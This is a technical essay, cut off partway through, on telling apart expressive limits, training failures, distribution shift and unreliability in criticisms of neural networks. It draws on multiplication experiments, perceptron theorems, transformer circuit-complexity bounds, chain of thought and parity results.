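# Model-class limits and practical unreliability: how to tell what a criticism of neural networks shows

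## Four kinds of failure, and how one complaint can mean any of them

Neural networks are the computing systems behind current language models, image recognisers and many other AI systems. Critics often say that "neural networks cannot do X", where X might be multiplication or planning. This can mean four different things. The first is that no network of a given design could do X, however its builders set it up. The second is that some network of that design could do X, but the usual way of building one never produces it. The third is that the network does X on inputs like the ones it learned from but fails on others. The fourth is that it does X most of the time, but nobody can predict when it will fail. Each claim needs a different test, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with another. For example, if a firm's network fails because customers send in unusual documents, redesigning the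 network is probably the wrong fix.

### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. It multiplies and adds using numbers called weights, and applies simple nonlinear operations, layer after layer. The designer chooses the architecture, meaning the layers and the connections between them, and training then sets the weights. An architecture's model class is the set of functions it can compute as its weights vary. For example, the formula y = ax + b has weights a and b, and its model class is a set of straight lines, so no choice of a and b can produce a parabola. An architecture has an expressive limit when no setting of its weights can perform a task.

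Different weights can produce the same function. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, an essay on why networks generalise, gives the example of shuffling a network's neurons, which rearranges the weights but leaves the function unchanged. Whether an architecture can do X depends on which functions it can represent, but training works by adjusting the weights.

It usually starts from random weights and a set of examples with known answers. A loss function L scores how far the network's outputs lie from those answers, and gradient descent lowers the score in small steps:

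θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ)

θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the step size. Each step moves the weights a little in the opposite direction, to reduce the loss. In practice, engineers compute each step on a small random batch of examples, because using all of them every time would take too much computation.

A low loss on the training examples doesn't show that a network will do well on new ones, because it may have memorised the training set. The lecture slides for MIT's *Statistical Learning Theory and Applications* describe experiments in which networks reached almost zero training error on images with random labels, which they could only have memorised. Engineers therefore keep some examples out of training and measure the error on this held-out data.

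Current language models are transformers, a kind of network that processes all positions of its input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one new token, which the surrounding program appends to the input before running the network again. Because the number of layers is fixed, each forward pass can do only a limited amount of computation. A model can work around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, which then form part of the input for the final answer. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) compares this to a student who fails to solve a problem in their head but solves it immediately with pen and paper. Many products also wrap the model in a harness, software that supplies tools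 such as a calculator. A critic who says what "the model" cannot do should specify whether the claim covers direct answers only, the model with its chain of thought, or the whole system including the harness.

### Where the error comes from

Learning theory has a standard way to divide up a network's mistakes. The version in Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, involves four predictors. Let A be the best predictor of any kind, B the best one in the model class, C the one in the model class with the lowest loss on the training examples, and D the one that training in fact returns, which may be a little worse than C because nobody runs the search to the very end. Write E(A) for the average loss of A over all the inputs it might meet, and likewise for the others. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one 0, this is simply the error rate. Then

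E(D) − E(A) = [E(B) − E(A)] + [E(C) − E(B)] + [E(D) − E(C)]

The middle terms cancel, so the equation holds by arithmetic alone. Bottou and Bousquet average both sides over random draws of the training set. The first bracket is the approximation error, which arises because the search is confined to one model class. The second is the estimation error, which arises because the training examples are a finite sample. The third is the optimisation error. E(A) itself is the irreducible error, which comes from smudged inputs and questions with no settled answer, and no learning system can remove it.

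Reducing one error term can increase another. A larger model class lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, since it offers more ways to fit the sample by accident. More examples lower the estimation error but take longer to process. When computing time is the main constraint, it can be better to stop the search early and use the time to process additional examples, so accepting some optimisation error may be sensible. Both estimation and optimisation error count as training failure here, because good weights exist but the procedure did not reach them with the data and computation available.

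Bottou and Bousquet leave out two things. They assume that training examples and later inputs come from a single probability distribution, but in use the distributions often differ, which is called distribution shift. Their predictors also give one answer per input, whereas a language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next.

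In an invented example of how the parts add up, a company trains a language model to read the total off scanned invoices from one country and then uses it in another.

| Source of error | Percentage points | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 1 | Whatever survives every intervention |
| Approximation | 1 | Try a larger model |
| Estimation | 3 | Add training data |
| Optimisation | 2 | Train longer, or differently |
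| **Total on held-out data** | **7** | Read off directly |
| Distribution shift | 11 | Subtract held-out error from field error |
| **Total in the field** | **18** | Read off directly, given checked answers |

The company can observe the 7% and 18% error rates and subtract to get the 11-point gap, but no measurement on the finished model will show how the 7 points divide. To find out, someone has to change the training, the data or the model and see how the error responds. Suppose longer training reduces the error from 7% to 5% and then stops helping. Those 2 points were optimisation error. Much more data then reduces it to 2%, and a larger model to 1%. The last point looks irreducible, though it could be a weakness that every model in the trial shared. A critic who demands a new architecture because of the 18% error rate is targeting only 1 of those 18 points.

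Real cases are harder to separate, because a larger model changes the estimation error along with the approximation error and may be easier or harder to train. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, an essay on the theory of deep learning, warns that approximation, generalisation and optimisation are difficult to disentangle in practice, partly because the same properties of real data help with more than one of them. The 11 points for shift are an even rougher estimate. They are just the difference between two totals, and the foreign invoices may have their own smudges, which retraining would not fix.

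An average error rate of 18% can also describe two very different systems. A consistent system fails every time on the same 18% of invoices. An erratic one has an 18% chance of failing each time it reads any invoice. If the company reads every invoice three times, the consistent system gets 18% of them wrong at least once and the erratic system 45% (1 − 0.82³). A majority vote over the three readings would cut the erratic system's error to about 9% but wouldn't change the consistent system's. The company therefore has to repeat the readings to measure run-to-run variation, even when it knows the average error precisely.

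### "Language models cannot multiply"

This complaint had good evidence behind it a few years ago, but without qualification it is now false of the best models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of 4-digit multiplications right in the baseline condition, though selection effects may have influenced that figure. The complaint is still a useful example because researchers have studied all four of the things it might mean.

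Taken as an expressive limit, the complaint that transformers cannot multiply means that no setting of a transformer's weights will multiply two 4-digit numbers without written intermediate steps. One working set of weights would refute that, and Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) produced one in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*. Their transformer has only two layers, with four attention heads per layer (the components that let one position draw on others). It writes the eight digits of the product one at a time, lowest first, and it scored 100% on 1,000 held-out problems. There are some 81 million pairs of 4-digit numbers, and that score is consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.3% at 95% confidence, but an error rate that low is not what people mean when they say transformers cannot multiply.

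The training version says that such weights exist and that ordinary training misses them. Here the same study is on the critics' side. Bai and colleagues trained a network of identical design on the same 80,800 problems, this time with only questions and answers to learn from, and it got about 1% of the products right. It did get 81% of the individual digits. The trouble lay in the middle of the answer, and the arithmetic of long multiplication shows why that part is harder. Number the digits from the right, starting at zero. Then digit k of the product is

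cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10, where sₖ is the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

and rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column before. The lowest digit needs one small product. Digit 3 draws on ten of them, four in its own column and six that reach it through the carry. The network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one quickly, then digit 2, and never the four in between.

Sixty passes through the data made no difference, and neither did a network with 12 layers. The network did learn when the training examples began with the written-out steps included and then lost eight tokens of them per pass, until only question and answer were left. It also learned, with 99% accuracy, when predicting the running sum at each digit was an additional training target. The claim that training cannot find good weights is therefore already false unless it names a procedure. If it names the ordinary procedure, refuting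 it would require reaching good weights by that procedure.

This case is fairly easy to diagnose using the error terms. The failing network got only about 1% of its own training problems right, so the trouble was not in generalising to new examples, which rules out estimation error. Its twin succeeded, which rules out approximation error. That leaves optimisation error, although the usual remedy of training longer has no effect here. According to Bai and colleagues, the weights have settled into a local optimum, where any small change increases the loss.

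Length generalisation is success on inputs longer than any seen in training. Testing a network on longer numbers shows whether it can do this for multiplication, and at least one network can. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) trained a network of 321 weights on binary numbers of 2 to 6 bits. The network, which repeatedly updates each cell of a grid from its immediate neighbours, then made no mistakes at any length Wei tried, up to 4,096 bits. A transformer working on the same grid learned the single update perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 0% beyond the training range when it had to repeat that update many times.

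So the length claim is false of neural networks in general and true of the transformers in Wei's comparison. The small network had a lot of help, though. Its grid starts with the product of every pair of digits already filled in, and during training it receives the correct next state of the grid at each step. Wei also disputes the usual explanation of why transformers struggle. Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependencies, the need to combine digits that are far apart. Wei attributes those dependencies to the one-dimensional layout and fixed number of layers, and regards multiplication itself as purely local. Neither disputes that transformers have enough expressive capacity to multiply numbers of a fixed length.

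The length claim is harder to test for commercial models, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts its problems for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 into in-domain and out-of-domain lengths. That is the right design if the dividing line matches the length of the longest problems in the actual training data.

A critic making the reliability complaint accepts that models can multiply but says nobody can count on them to do it correctly. In *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 solved eight of ten problems multiplying 5-digit numbers on the first run and all ten on each of the next two. A single run can't confirm or refute a claim about reliability. Refuting it takes many runs and an agreed tolerance. For example, supporting an error rate below 1% takes about 300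 right answers in a row. Some critics set a stricter standard. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) measures the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. Even a model with 99% accuracy should be expected to make one mistake in 100 problems, and it has only a 37% chance of making none.

The same evidence often fits several of these kinds of failure. In the tests of *AI-rithmetic* (2026), frontier models became less accurate at adding two numbers as the numbers got longer, except for a model that could run code. The drop looks like failed length generalisation, but it could equally be plain unreliability. A model with a 99.5% chance of getting each digit right will get a 20-digit sum right only about 90% of the time, even if its accuracy per digit is the same at every length. *AI-rithmetic* concludes that current architectures, data mixtures and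 training practices do not suffice for accurate addition, but that conclusion does not identify which of them is responsible.

Test conditions also matter. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 gets 14.2% of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning. Two critics could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if they tested it at different reasoning settings.

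### Why failing systems do not prove a limit

An expressive limit is a claim about every possible setting of the weights. One counterexample disproves it, but no number of failures can prove it, because there are always settings that nobody has tried. The settings people have tried are also a poor sample, because they all came from similar training runs. Had Bai and colleagues stopped after ordinary training, they would have had a small network and a much larger one, both stuck near 1%. A failure that persists as networks get larger looks exactly like a limit of the architecture, even when, as in this case, it isn't one.

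Something similar happened in vision research. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes a study in which nine image-recognition networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, a task people find trivial. The networks stayed at or near chance, and the researchers inferred a "fundamental inability" of feedforward networks, those without internal feedback loops, to learn visual relations efficiently and robustly. Firestone looked for other explanations, found none that fitted, and accepted that the difference was deep. A few months later, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, reported that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. The nine failures were good evidence that those networks, trained in that way, could not do the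 task, but weak evidence about feedforward networks in general.

A critic needs a proof only for the expressive claim. The other three claims have little or none of this asymmetry, because failures can directly support them. If a training procedure fails in fifty out of fifty runs, each with new random starting weights, that is evidence about the procedure. Failures on new kinds of input support a claim about shift, and failures on repeated runs support a claim about reliability.

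A counterexample shows that good weights exist, but not whether anyone would find them without special measures. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* points to fractal-like functions that deep networks can express but do not learn in practice. Success with 4-digit numbers also doesn't show whether a network can handle 40-digit ones. Claims about how one fixed network handles inputs of every length need theorems, which compare transformers with classes of logical circuits.

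### Competence and performance

Linguists have long used a related distinction, drawn by Noam Chomsky, between competence (what a speaker knows of a language) and performance (what the speaker does with it on a given occasion). Native speakers of English sometimes say "swimmed" or fail to follow a sentence with too many nested clauses. They know the grammar but make these mistakes because their attention or working memory fails.

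Firestone proposes judging machines by the standard psychologists apply to infants and animals. Poor motor control explains why babies drop their toys better than ignorance that things fall, because babies stare longer, as if surprised, at an object that floats without support. The same standard can also confirm a difference in capacity. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He still did not acquire its syntax, which strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

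Millière and Rathkopf define a language model's competence without reference to knowledge, as its computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They describe several ways a capable model can fail. The test may demand a skill unrelated to the capacity being tested. The model may have too few tokens in which to work out an answer. Or one mechanism inside the network may interfere with another, as when memorised answers get in the way of a general method the network has also learned. In one of their examples, people did better than models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few worked examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* uses similar reasoning to suggest that GPT models may be able to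 work out what another person has in mind but do not do so spontaneously.

This two-way distinction is coarser than the four kinds of failure. "The model lacks the competence" covers both an expressive limit and a training failure, which have very different implications for the next model. The distinction also allows the opposite of the critics' mistake, because a defender can use "under ideal conditions" to excuse anything. If every failure counts as mere performance, no result could show that a competence is missing, and the defender's claim is as untestable as "neural networks fundamentally cannot". Defenders can avoid this by specifying the conditions beforehand, such as the number of tokens, the tools and the prompt. Even then, a buyer may not care that a model reads invoices well under ideal conditions if it reads them badly in the accounts department.

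### Proofs and measurements

People often confuse the kind of failure a criticism alleges with whether its evidence is a proof or a measurement. Either kind of evidence can be about the architecture or about practice. For example, the most direct evidence about what small transformers can express came from an experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained a network that multiplies.

Meanwhile much of the mathematics concerns training. Bottou and Bousquet show that, for a simple family of models with d weights and n training examples, estimation and optimisation error together come to at most

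c(ρ + √(d/n))

where c is a constant and ρ measures how far the search stopped short of the best fit. Four times as many examples halve the second part. Nothing in the formula refers to layers or attention, and it applies to any model whose output is linear in its weights. Other theorems concern shift, and bound the error on new inputs by the error on old ones plus a measure of how far the two kinds of input differ.

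Theorems about model classes can also establish what networks can do. According to the MIT slides, a network with a single hidden layer and a suitable nonlinearity can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. But without further assumptions about the function, the number of weights needed may grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

A proof applies to a system only if the system meets the proof's assumptions. The classical guarantee that gradient descent will reach the lowest loss requires a loss function with no separate valleys and a small enough step size. According to the same slides, neural networks violate both conditions. Training works anyway, though nobody fully understands why, so it would have been a mistake to conclude from the missing guarantee that large networks could not learn.

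The quickest way to classify an impossibility theorem is to check whether it rules out weight settings or learning procedures. A theorem that no setting of the weights computes a function is about the model class. If the theorem shows only that no learning procedure can reliably find the function from a given number of examples, it is about training, and a procedure with more examples or a different training signal may still find it, as happened with the 4-digit multiplier.

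## Checking whether the architecture can represent a solution

### One threshold unit and exclusive-or

The best-known early theorem about weight settings concerns a network with a single unit. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort simple images into two classes. At its core was a linear threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold t and 0 otherwise. Exclusive-or is the function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ could compute it. Each of the four possible inputs would then impose a condition:

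- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Since w₁ and w₂ both exceed t, their sum exceeds 2t, which is at least t because t is at least 0. So w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the condition for inputs 1 and 1. No weights work, so better training could not have helped. Rosenblatt's learning rule always finds suitable weights when they exist.

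A hidden layer removes the limit. Let one hidden unit output 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, and let a second output 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. The output unit subtracts the second output from the first and checks whether the result exceeds 0.5. If exactly one input is 1, only the first hidden unit outputs 1, so the network outputs 1. If both inputs are 0 or both are 1, the hidden units' outputs are equal, so the network outputs 0. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes how David Rumelhart and colleagues extended this in 1986 to parity, the question of whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even. For n bits, n hidden units check whether the number of ones is at least 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, and the output unit alternately adds and subtracts their outputs.

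Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) covered much more than exclusive-or. Their perceptrons had a layer of fixed detectors between the image and the threshold unit, and each detector could compute any function of the pixels it received. Such a perceptron can compute exclusive-or as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, using a detector that fires when both inputs are 1. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many pixels a detector must receive. They proved that computing the parity of n pixels requires at least one detector that receives all n.

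A threshold unit can compute whether the number of ones among n pixels is odd only if at least one of its detectors receives all n pixels. To see why, suppose no detector receives more than d pixels. Averaging the unit's weighted sum over every rearrangement of the pixels gives a polynomial in k, the number of ones, of degree at most d. This average must be above the threshold when k is odd and not above it when k is even, so it must cross the threshold n times as k goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree at most d can do this at most d times, so d is at least n. Minsky and Papert also proved that no fixed number of pixels per detector is enough to decide whether a figure is connected in large images.

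The theorems in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* cover networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" that the extension to deeper networks would be "sterile", and called for research to confirm or reject it. Many readers took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general, applying correct theorems to a larger model class than they covered. People often blame the book for the field's decline in the 1970s, though funders were already turning to other kinds of AI. Specialists already knew that networks with hidden layers could compute exclusive-or, but they lacked a good way to train them.

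### Universal approximation

The theorem that one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function dates from 1989, when George Cybenko, and independently Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved it. The order of the quantifiers matters in this universal approximation theorem. For every continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K, and every tolerance ε > 0, there exist a number of hidden units N and a set of weights such that

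|f(x) − Σ vᵢσ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)| < ε for every x in K

The sum runs over the N hidden units, and σ is the nonlinear operation each unit applies. Moshe Leshno and colleagues showed in 1993 that, for continuous σ, the theorem holds exactly when σ is not a polynomial. For example, if σ squares its input, any weighted sum of the units is quadratic, however many units there are.

N comes after f and ε in the statement, so it can depend on both. The theorem is therefore about networks of all sizes taken together, and any fixed size still has functions it cannot approximate well.

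A network with N hidden units can approximate f(x) = x² between 0 and 1 with N connected straight pieces if it uses the nonlinearity ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the pieces meet the curve at evenly spaced points, the largest error is 1/(4N²), or 0.0001 with fifty units. Outside this region, the last straight piece continues, so at x = 10 the fifty-unit network outputs 18.82 instead of 100. Adding units would reduce the error between 0 and 1 but leave the output at x = 10 close to 19.

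The width needed depends heavily on the function. With ten inputs, an equally fine grid has almost 10¹⁷ cells, and a very irregular function might need a comparable number of units. The sum of ten squares needs only 500 units, fifty for each square. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the weights. A person can work them out by hand for x², but not for recognising faces.

A large enough network can compute any function of n bits exactly. But Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, point out that the network built by the naive construction grows exponentially with n. So for inputs of bounded length, any limit on what networks can represent is a limit on networks of a certain size. The question is harder for language models, because the same weights have to handle both short and long inputs.

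### What one forward pass can compute

A transformer combines information from different positions by attention. For position i, each attention head computes a score sᵢⱼ for every position j that it can draw on, and converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The weights add up to 1, and the head returns the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

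Complexity theorists analyse this kind of computation using circuits. A circuit is an arrangement of logic gates without loops, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Since each circuit takes inputs of one length, theorists study families with one circuit for each length n. TC0 is the class of problems that such families can solve when threshold gates are allowed, the depth is constant, and the number of gates grows polynomially with n. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least k of its inputs are 1, so it is Rosenblatt's unit with equal weights.

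Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one forward pass of a transformer can only solve problems in TC0 if its numbers have about log n bits of precision, where n is the number of positions in the input. That is enough bits to number every position (20 bits suffice for a million). The proof builds a circuit that imitates the transformer. Each layer has to multiply, divide, exponentiate and add up n numbers, and threshold circuits can do all of these in constant depth. If imitating one layer takes depth D, then imitating L layers takes at most L × D, whatever the length of the input. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, showed that the limit remains even if the number of bits grows as any polynomial in n, so it does not come from rounding to log n bits.

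Both results also require the circuits to be uniform, which means a simple procedure can generate the circuit for each input length. Without this condition, a designer could build the answers into the circuits, which could then solve some problems that no computer program can.

Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism. Processing all positions at once makes transformers practical to train on huge amounts of text, but leaves only a fixed number of layers for steps that must be done in order. They speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits.

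The standard example of a task with many successive steps is tracking permutations of five objects. Someone lines up five cups, swaps pairs of them n times, and asks for the final order. A person can follow the swaps one at a time, remembering only which of the 120 possible orders is current. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that this problem is complete for NC1, the class of problems solvable by uniform circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows in proportion to log n. This means that if TC0 contained the problem, it would contain all of NC1. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they are equal, the TC0 bound does not rule out tracking the cups.

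Other exclusions depend on similar conjectures. Chiang's example is deciding whether a logical formula made of true, false, "and", "or" and "not" is true, which is also complete for NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples include Horn-clause satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether statements such as "A is true", "if A and B, then C" and "B and C are not both true" can all hold together. One forward pass cannot solve it unless TC0 equals P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Excluding the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus, needs no conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a proof that it lies outside the strictly uniform version of TC0 that Chiang uses.

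Chiang notes that integer multiplication is in TC0, even for numbers whose length grows polynomially with n, so the TC0 bound can't explain why language models multiply badly. A particular transformer may still be unable to multiply numbers of every length, because TC0 is only an upper bound on what transformers can compute. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, report that transformers reach this bound if their layers can widen as inputs grow, but real transformers have a fixed width.

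### What chain of thought adds

The TC0 bound applies to a network that answers immediately after reading its input. With chain of thought, every token the model writes adds another forward pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens.

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite list of internal states and a head that moves along a tape of cells. At each step it reads the symbol in the current cell, writes a new one, moves one cell left or right and changes state. To imitate it, the transformer writes a token for each step that records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. A fixed number of layers can then work out the next token:

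1. Attention over the earlier tokens adds up the moves, which gives the head's current position.
2. Another attention head finds the most recent step at which the machine's head was in the same position.
3. The token for that step shows which symbol is in the cell now. If there is no such step, the symbol comes from the original input.
4. A feed-forward network looks up what the machine does in its current state with that symbol.

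For example, suppose the head starts at cell 0 and moves right, right and left. It is now at cell 1, where it last wrote a symbol at step 2, so the transformer copies the symbol from the second token. The transformer can reconstruct any cell from the record of past steps, so it doesn't need to store the tape.

How much chain of thought adds depends on the number of tokens. About log n tokens add almost nothing, and Kolaitis and Sengupta place transformers with chains this short within TC0. There are only polynomially many chains of that length, so a circuit could check all of them in parallel. About n tokens are enough to track the five cups, with one token for the order after each swap. With polynomially many tokens, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. With no limit on the number of tokens, it can compute anything a Turing machine can, which is what people mean when they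 call transformers with chain of thought Turing-complete.

These proofs have assumptions too. Merrill and Sabharwal use idealised attention and slightly altered layer normalisation, the operation that rescales the vectors between layers. Their precision also grows with the total length of the input and chain. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that ordinary softmax attention is Turing-complete, again with precision that grows logarithmically. Chain of thought still brings a large gain at finite precision, since *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a result that it lets constant-depth transformers solve inherently serial problems.

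Real models can't write an unlimited number of tokens, just as real computers don't have unlimited tape. The practical obstacle is how many tokens a solution can require. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for deciding whether one point in a network of one-way streets can be reached from another takes a number of tokens proportional to the square of the input's length. A map that takes up 10,000 tokens would therefore require on the order of 100 million tokens of reasoning, far more than the context window of 256,000 tokens that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example. The result also concerns weights that somebody could set by hand, so it doesn't show that a model can be trained to write long chains correctly.

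### Parity, and how assumptions decide the verdict

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved the first limit on a transformer's ability to compute parity in one forward pass. Later work reached different conclusions under different assumptions.

| Assumptions about the transformer | Can some weights compute parity at every length? | Result |
|---|---|---|
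| Hard attention, any fixed number of layers | No | Hahn |
| Softmax attention, constant precision | No | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Softmax attention, one layer | No | Kozachinskiy and colleagues |
| Softmax attention, two layers, position signal that depends on input length | Yes | Chiang and Cholak |
| Softmax attention, four layers, position signal independent of input length | Yes | Kozachinskiy and colleagues |

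With hard attention, each head copies the vector from the one position with the highest score. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) explains that theorists use this simplification because the exponentials in softmax are difficult to analyse. It also makes Hahn's proof possible. Hahn fixes a small fraction of the input bits at values that produce the highest scores. Each head in the first layer then depends on only a few of the remaining bits, because the others can never get the highest score. Repeating this layer by layer leaves an output that depends on at most c of the free bits, where c doesn't grow with the input length n. In a long enough input, some free bit therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping it changes the parity but not the answer, so the transformer gets one of the two inputs wrong.

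This argument fails for softmax attention, where every position gets some weight. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) shows that even a small change to hard attention, splitting the weight equally among tied positions, makes it more powerful, because a head can then count by averaging over many positions.

For softmax attention, Hahn proved the weaker result that changing one input symbol changes the output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the input length. The transformer could still be right every time, but with less confidence as the input grows. Chiang and Cholak then built a transformer that does this. Its first attention layer averages the input, which gives k/n, where k is the number of ones. A feed-forward network compares this with i/n at each position i and puts a mark at position k. In the next layer, one head gives extra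 weight to odd positions and another to even positions, and the difference between their outputs is positive if the mark is in an odd position and negative if it is in an even one. For the string 1011, the mark goes at position 3, so the difference is positive and the number of ones is odd.

Chiang and Cholak ran this network on strings of up to 1,000 bits and it made no mistakes. But according to their formula, on a string of 999 bits it gives the correct answer a probability of at most about 0.5000005. A program that sampled its answer from these probabilities, as language models often sample their tokens, would be right only about half the time. Layer normalisation can fix this by scaling the tiny difference up to a fixed size. The fix is complete only if a small constant is set to zero, and as far as Chiang and Cholak know, every implementation includes that constant for numerical stability.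 With the constant in place, confidence improves but still declines as the strings get longer. So the claim that "transformers cannot compute parity" is false if computing parity only requires giving the right answer, though it is much closer to true if the network must also be confident.

The assumption about precision has a similar effect. If the number of bits is constant, attention cannot spread evenly over longer and longer inputs, and the transformer can solve only problems in AC0, the class that constant-depth circuits can solve without threshold gates. This class does not contain parity. With log n bits, the limit becomes TC0, which contains parity because Rumelhart's network is a threshold circuit of constant depth. Real computers use constant precision, so strictly speaking the AC0 limit applies to them, but it may only matter for very long inputs. A 16-bit floating-point counter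 that increases by one gets stuck at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back down, while a 32-bit one gets stuck at 16,777,216.

Another weakness of the two-layer construction is that the signal i/n depends on the length of the whole input, which isn't available at early positions when a language model reads from left to right. The four-layer construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues avoids this and needs no layer normalisation. They also proved that a single layer is not enough, using average sensitivity, the number of bits in a typical input that would change the answer if flipped individually. For parity this number is n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For any function that a one-layer transformer computes, it grows no faster than about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

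These conclusions all concern a single forward pass. With chain of thought, the model can write down the running parity after each bit, and then even hard attention is sufficient. Ordinary training still fails to find weights that compute parity in one pass. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) interpret this failure as a sign of an optimisation barrier.

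### Running the check

Suppose a depot keeps parcels in five lockers and records each time staff swap two parcels. It gives a language model a log of 200 swaps and asks which parcel is now in which locker. The model answers incorrectly, and an engineer blames the transformer architecture. The following steps test that diagnosis.

1. **Name the object.** The claim could be about one forward pass, the model with chain of thought, or the model with tools. If the model may run code, a program of a few lines solves the problem, and the limits of a single pass hardly matter. If it may write out its reasoning, it can record the arrangement after each swap. Suppose here that the depot demands an immediate answer, so the object is one forward pass.

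2. **Look for an explicit construction.** The network doesn't have to go through the swaps one at a time. It can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, and 200 swaps take eight rounds. In each round, attention fetches one rearrangement and a feed-forward network combines it with another. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible combinations, and Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, show that a feed-forward network can compute any such finite table exactly. Their collection of hand-built components also includes attention heads that look up a given position.

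3. **Look for a lower bound.** This is a proof that the task needs more of some resource than the network has. Papers on transformers often call the same result an upper bound on expressive power. Here the relevant result is that one forward pass stays within TC0, while tracking five objects is complete for NC1.

4. **List its assumptions.** The number of layers is fixed, the precision grows at most polynomially, and TC0 differs from NC1. The bound also concerns exact answers at every length, so a network that works up to some length and fails beyond it would not contradict it.

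5. **Ask whether it bites at the input sizes that matter.** The construction needs one more round each time the number of swaps doubles, so any fixed number of layers runs out eventually. But a million swaps take only 20 rounds, and large language models have dozens of layers. At 200 swaps the bound does not explain the error, and the engineer should find out whether training ever produced weights that do the job.

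## Checking whether training finds the solution

The depot's engineer now knows that some weights can track 200 swaps, but training can't use the construction that proves it. Gradient descent only follows the slope of the loss. The slope may carry almost no information about where the good weights are, or the good weights may fill such a small region that the steps miss it.

### A worst case with three units

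In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with n inputs, two hidden threshold units and one output unit. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights classify every example in a given training set correctly. A method that could decide this in polynomial time for every training set could also be used to solve thousands of other problems in polynomial time, many of them in scheduling and routing. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

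The proof turns a puzzle into a training set. Suppose a school wants to split its pupils into two teams so that no club has all its members on the same team. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete. Now give the network one input per pupil, and suppose its output unit accepts an input only if both hidden units accept it. (Blum and Rivest add a few examples that force it to work this way.) The training set makes these demands:

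- The network must accept the input of all zeros.
- It must reject every input with a single 1, which stands for one pupil.
- It must accept every input with 1s for exactly the members of one club.

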